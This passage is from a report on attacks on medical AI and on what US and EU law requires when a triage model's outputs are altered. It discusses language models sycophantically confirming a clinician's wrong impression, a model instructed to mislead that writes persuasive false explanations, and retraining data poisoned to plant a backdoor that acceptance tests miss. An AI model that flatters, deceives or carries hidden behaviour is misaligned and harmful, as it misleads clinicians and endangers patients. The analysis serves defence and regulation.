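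Doctors who record their own judgment may also need to keep it from the model until the model has given its own. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes a loop in which a clinician's wrong first impression steers the model, and the model's confident agreement then seems to confirm that impression. The paper proposes having the clinician and the model record independent judgments before sharing them, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

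For a conversation with many steps, one note at the start is unlikely to be enough. In the example of the drowsy patient, the doctor might correctly write "possible narrowed arteries" and still be talked out of it by the third exchange. Rereading the note before giving any treatment would at least make the change of mind visible. This remedy takes little effort and also works when the software omits a warning, because the doctor has already looked for the problem. It does not protect against false data, because the doctor's own judgment would be based on the same data.

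### Explanations

The evidence for asking the software to justify its advice is weak. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports on a study in *JAMA* in which about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73%. Predictions from an unbiased model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with an explanation.

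Explanations thus recovered only about a fifth of the loss, even though they revealed the fault. One of the biased models diagnosed heart failure in overweight patients, and its explanation highlighted body fat as the reason. A clinician who thought about it should have seen that body fat was irrelevant.

An attacker would be unlikely to leave such an obvious clue. The biased model's explanation at least pointed to the information the model had actually used, but a language model instructed to mislead can write whatever argument best supports the harmful choice. Explanations might still help with unintentional errors, but in this kind of attack the intruder controls them too.

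### A second reader and the right to refuse

A second doctor helps most when they reach a conclusion independently. If two physicians each had an independent 49% chance of choosing the harmful option, both would choose it 24% of the time, and in many of the other cases their disagreement would reveal a problem. If both consulted the same corrupted assistant, it might mislead them about the same patients, and the benefit could shrink to almost nothing. Gaube's finding suggests that a second doctor who sees the first doctor's opinion may also defer to it. No trial described here tested a second doctor against an adversarial model, so the case for one rests on reasoning. A second doctor is also expensive, and two radiologists who look at the same forged scan can both be deceived.

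Doctors also need permission to override the software without being punished, because a doctor who fears having to justify every departure from the AI's advice may follow a recommendation that looks wrong. But this permission can help only doctors who already doubt the advice. Barrit's physicians were free to choose, with no patient at risk and no manager to answer to, and they still made the harmful choice about half the time.

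Those doubts could be more useful to a hospital than to the doctor who has them. About 26% of the physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial model reported something unusual about it. If the same assistant misled ten doctors, and each had an independent 26% chance of reporting something odd, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. That figure is optimistic, because busy doctors report less than study participants, and a normal assistant would also give some odd-looking answers. Still, a hospital that made reporting easy and compared reports across wards might detect an attack that almost no individual doctor had recognised.

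## What US and European rules require when outputs are altered

When a hospital discovers an attack, whom it must notify can depend on whether the intruder saw patient data or only changed something.

Suppose that on 1 March an intruder uses a stolen administrator password to change the settings of an emergency department's triage software. The intruder raises the threshold for level 2 from a 10% to a 15% predicted risk of needing critical care, and copies no patient data. A technician notices the change on 1 July, 122 days later. If the department has 200 arrivals a day and 3% of them score between the two thresholds, the software has by then recommended level 3 instead of level 2 for about 730 patients. If their scores averaged 12% and were accurate, about 88 of them needed critical care.

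### HIPAA protects integrity but defines a breach more narrowly

The *Technical safeguards* section of HIPAA's Security Rule (eCFR) requires American hospitals to protect electronic patient data from "improper alteration or destruction," verify users' identities, and record and examine activity in systems that use patient data. Better identity checks might have made the stolen password useless, and anyone who examined the logs in March could have seen the change.

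The rule also describes an electronic check that nobody has altered the data, but makes it "addressable". A hospital can leave out an addressable measure if it documents why the measure isn't reasonable there and adopts an equivalent where that is reasonable. The check might not have helped in this case. The integrity standard doesn't clearly cover the threshold, because it is a setting rather than patient information. The triage levels are patient data, but the software calculated and stored the wrong levels, so their hashes would match.

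HIPAA's definition of a security incident fits the attack better, because it includes unauthorised modification of information and interference with a system's operations. The hospital must respond, limit the harm as far as practicable and document the outcome. But according to HHS, the Security Rule generally doesn't require hospitals to report incidents to anyone outside. A supplier that handles patient data for the hospital must report incidents it knows of, but only to the hospital. According to HHS's *OCR Settles Four Ransomware Investigations*, hospitals must also assess risks to integrity in advance, so a risk analysis that considers only theft and outages is incomplete.

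The duty to tell patients depends on whether there was a breach, which eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* defines as the "acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" of patient data without permission, in a way that compromises its security or privacy. The definition doesn't mention alteration. The Security Rule counts the ability to modify data as "access", but Code of Federal Regulations' *Applicability* (2013) says this meaning doesn't apply to the breach rule.

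If the settings page showed no patient data and the intruder opened nothing else, there was probably no breach under HIPAA, so the hospital wouldn't have to notify anyone. If the intruder also opened the department's patient list to watch the effect, the law presumes a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the data were compromised. The hospital has to consider at least what the data were, who had access to them, whether that person actually acquired or viewed them, and how far it has reduced the risk, but it doesn't have to consider whether the data are still correct.

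A broader reading is possible. HHS's *FACT SHEET* on ransomware treats encryption by an attacker as a disclosure, because the attacker has taken possession or control of the data. It adds that a high risk to the data's integrity may indicate a compromise, in which case hospitals must notify patients. A lawyer for one of the 730 patients could argue that whoever controlled the threshold also controlled the triage levels. That would stretch guidance written about encrypted files, where the attacker controls the data directly.

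If the intruder did open a list of 40 patients, the hospital would have to notify them without unreasonable delay and no later than 30 August, 60 days after discovery. Because the list has fewer than 500 patients, the hospital would have until 60 days after the end of the year to tell HHS. The 730 patients whose priority fell would get no notice unless they were also on the list.

The notification period can also start before anyone notices the breach. HIPAA counts a breach as discovered on the first day the hospital would have known about it through reasonable diligence. If a weekly log review would have revealed the intrusion by 8 March, the deadline for notifying the 40 patients passed on 7 May, almost eight weeks before the technician found the change.

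The notice must describe what happened, the types of data involved, how patients can protect themselves and what the hospital is doing in response. Hospitals don't have to state whether the records are still accurate, which may help explain why the notices after the Cerner theft included so little about accuracy.

In January 2025, HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule, published as *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (Federal Register, 2025). The proposal would make most addressable measures compulsory but would not add alteration to the definition of a breach. HHS has since moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026).

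### American device law

The FDA's rules apply only if the triage software is a medical device. US law exempts some decision support software for health professionals, but only if it doesn't analyse images or signals and lets users review the basis of each recommendation so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, and relaxed its approach to some tools that give a single recommendation.

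An emergency triage tool probably still counts as a device, because a nurse with a full waiting room has little time to review how it reached a score. The supplier might disagree, particularly if the tool displays its reasons, as the one in Levin's study does. If the tool isn't a device, neither the FDA's security requirements nor its rules on reporting harm apply.

If the tool is a medical device, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code) probably applies. It covers devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. The manufacturer must plan how to find and fix vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance of security, release patches, and give the FDA a list of software components.

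These duties belong to the company that applies to sell the device, not to the hospital, and they don't include reporting this intrusion. If the intruder had used a flaw in the product instead of a stolen password, the manufacturer would have to release a patch, as soon as possible if the flaw could cause uncontrolled risks. Section 524B took effect in March 2023 and applies to new submissions. It doesn't cover a tool authorised earlier until the manufacturer makes a change that requires a new submission, although the FDA keeps its general powers over older devices.

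FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance issued on 3 February, gives the most specific advice on preventing this attack. It recommends that devices protect critical settings, check that their configuration is authentic before using it, record configuration changes as security events and store those records off the device. With these features, the hospital's device would have recorded the change where the intruder couldn't easily erase the record, though someone would still have had to read it.

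Not all of the recommended checks would have worked. The change came from a genuine administrator account, so the software might have accepted the new configuration as authentic. A threshold of 15% would also have passed a safe-range check. Multi-factor authentication for administrators, also recommended, would have been more useful because a stolen password alone would not have been enough to log in. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can meet section 524B in other ways.

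The FDA's guidance generally doesn't treat the loss of confidential health information as a direct effect on safety, and it refers manufacturers to HIPAA instead. American law therefore splits this incident awkwardly between two sets of rules. HIPAA's breach rule applies to hospitals but covers data that someone obtained or saw. The FDA deals with devices that could injure patients, but section 524B places its duties on manufacturers.

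The FDA also has AI-specific guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), but it was still marked "Draft" and "Not for implementation" in July 2026. It covers data poisoning and inputs designed to fool a model, which earlier sections of the law cover only through general terms such as "cybersecure". Even a final version would contain only recommendations.

Separate federal rules cover harm from devices. If the tool may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. The hospital has the same deadline for reporting a serious injury to the manufacturer. The manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The deadline is five working days when the manufacturer must act to prevent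 an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

In the example, the hospital would need to review the roughly 88 critically ill patients to learn whether a longer wait had contributed to any deaths or injuries. If it found no serious harm, it would not have to report the malfunction, though it could do so voluntarily. The manufacturer might still have to report the malfunction after learning of it, but could argue that its product had worked as someone had configured it.

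### Alteration under the GDPR

European data protection law does not share HIPAA's gap. Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful "destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" personal data. Alteration therefore qualifies even if the intruder reads and copies nothing. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national authorities, calls this an integrity breach in its guidelines on notification.

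The GDPR probably covers the false triage levels, because they are information about identifiable patients and were wrong because of a breach of security. A lawyer for the hospital could object that the threshold isn't personal data and that nobody altered the levels, since they were wrong when the software created them. The wording leaves some room for this argument, but it would be odd if the GDPR covered an intruder who changed 730 stored levels by hand and not one who made the software store 730 false ones. A hospital that relied on the objection to stay silent would be taking a considerable risk.

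The hospital would have to notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, so by 4 July. It could skip this only if the breach was unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, which is implausible when seriously ill patients waited too long. Because the risk is probably high, it would also have to tell the affected patients without undue delay, including the 730 who may not be notified under HIPAA. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72 hours to 96 and requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches, which would probably still include this one.

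To prevent such breaches, Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including the continuing integrity of systems and regular testing of safeguards. It doesn't prescribe a particular test, so the hospital would have to justify why nobody had checked the threshold for four months.

### Cyber incidents and device incidents in Europe

NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in essential services, covers healthcare providers, usually those with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover and assets. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so a changed threshold in a medical AI system counts whether or not personal data is involved. Hospitals covered by the directive must report significant incidents, including those that could cause considerable damage to other people.

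The hospital reports the incident to the national cybersecurity response team or another competent authority. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month after that. In the example, these would be due on 2 July, 4 July and 4 August. NIS2 also requires access controls, incident handling and attention to suppliers' security, any of which might have prevented the change or shortened the four months. Because NIS2 is a directive, the details depend on each country's law.

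The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer of a device to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten if someone died. Triage software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally a device under the regulation. An incident includes any deterioration in a device's performance, and it is serious if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in someone's health.

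This deadline is of little use if the manufacturer never learns of the incident. Under the regulation, member states must encourage hospitals to report serious incidents, but whether hospitals are required to report depends on national law. As in the United States, the manufacturer might also argue that the hospital's password was at fault, not its device. But the regulation requires manufacturers to design software with information security in mind and to specify the protections that a hospital's network needs. An investigator could therefore ask why one password was enough to change a setting that affected every patient.

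### The AI Act and its postponed dates

The EU's AI Act describes these attacks more precisely than the other laws do. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders "to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial inputs. An attacker who used a password stolen from the hospital to change the threshold would alter the system's outputs, but the developer could argue that the stolen password was not a vulnerability of its system.

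Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. The Pakistani trial of physicians trained in AI suggested that awareness of this bias gives limited protection.

None of these duties would apply to an attack discovered in July 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments that entered into force on 27 July, moved the start dates of the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices that need an outside assessment.

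The Act's separate list of high-risk uses, to which the earlier date applies, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A triage tool that is also a medical device seems to belong to both groups, so a cautious supplier would prepare for December 2027. A tool that reads CT scans would have until August 2028. The Act generally exempts systems already in use before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline, but a private hospital could keep using an old triage model without these protections for years.

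The AI Act will add little to the reporting of physical harm from medical devices. When the AI is itself a medical device, the Act requires incident reports only for violations of fundamental rights, and deaths and injuries must still be reported under the Medical Device Regulation. The hospital will have to monitor the system, tell the supplier about serious incidents and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Six months of logs would cover a four-month attack but would not reach back to the start of an error as old as QRISK2's.

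### Do existing laws suffice?

The case for relying on existing security and device law is fairly strong for this incident. The intruder used a stolen password to change a number in a settings file, which does not depend on AI. The Security Rule already requires American hospitals to control access and examine activity, and NIS2 and the GDPR already require European ones to protect the integrity of their systems and data. More rules would not help a hospital that ignores these. If the hospital had used multi-factor authentication and someone had read the logs, the attack would probably have failed or ended within days.

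Any additional reporting duty would also take time from the few people handling the incident. A European hospital that found the change on 1 July could already owe reports to a cybersecurity authority and a data protection authority within three days, while it was still trying to find out which patients had been harmed.

This argument is weaker for the United States than for Europe, because the American problem includes a gap in the law as well as poor compliance. A hospital could follow HIPAA exactly and still not have to tell 730 patients that false triage levels had delayed their care. Adding unauthorised alteration to HIPAA's definition of a breach would close that gap without a new law on AI. Congress or HHS would need to limit the change to alterations that could affect care, because hospitals might otherwise have to notify patients about changes as minor as a wrong postcode.

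Hospital-built tools are harder to fit into the existing rules. Section 524B applies to whoever submits a device to the FDA, so a hospital that writes its own triage model and never submits it has no duties under that section. HIPAA still applies to the patient data. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation lets hospitals make devices for their own patients under conditions that include quality management and a review of experience in use. These hospitals must meet the relevant safety requirements but do not have the manufacturer's duty to report serious incidents. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses should cover hospital-built emergency triage, but a hospital-built model that reads scans would probably not count as high-risk, because it has no outside assessment.

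Vendor updates create another gap. The February 2026 FDA guidance lists "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity" among changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity. That is reasonable when the danger is a new network connection, but much less so when someone has poisoned the data used to retrain the model, because poisoning can change the model's answers without changing the program's structure or connections. When such an update needs a submission, the manufacturer can largely refer to the security plan it has already filed.

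Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve planned changes to an AI device in advance, so that it doesn't need a new submission for each update. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes what an earlier version expected a plan to contain: the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The required testing should catch an update that makes the model worse overall, but it could miss a backdoor for the same reason that a hospital's acceptance tests could. The FDA could reduce this risk by asking manufacturers to state in their plans where new training data comes from.

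The largest gap in the rules is undetected incidents. In this example, the reporting deadlines start when the hospital or manufacturer becomes aware of a problem, although HIPAA's can also start when a diligent hospital would have known about it. A hospital that never checks its thresholds could therefore have less to report than one that checks them daily. Regulators can penalise neglect under general duties to test security, but usually only after something else has exposed it.

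A rule requiring hospitals to replay reference cases every day and keep the results would address this directly. Daily tests could have exposed the change on 2 March, after about six patients had been misranked instead of 730. Small hospitals might need their suppliers to run the tests, but daily replay would still cost far less than reviewing four months of emergency admissions.
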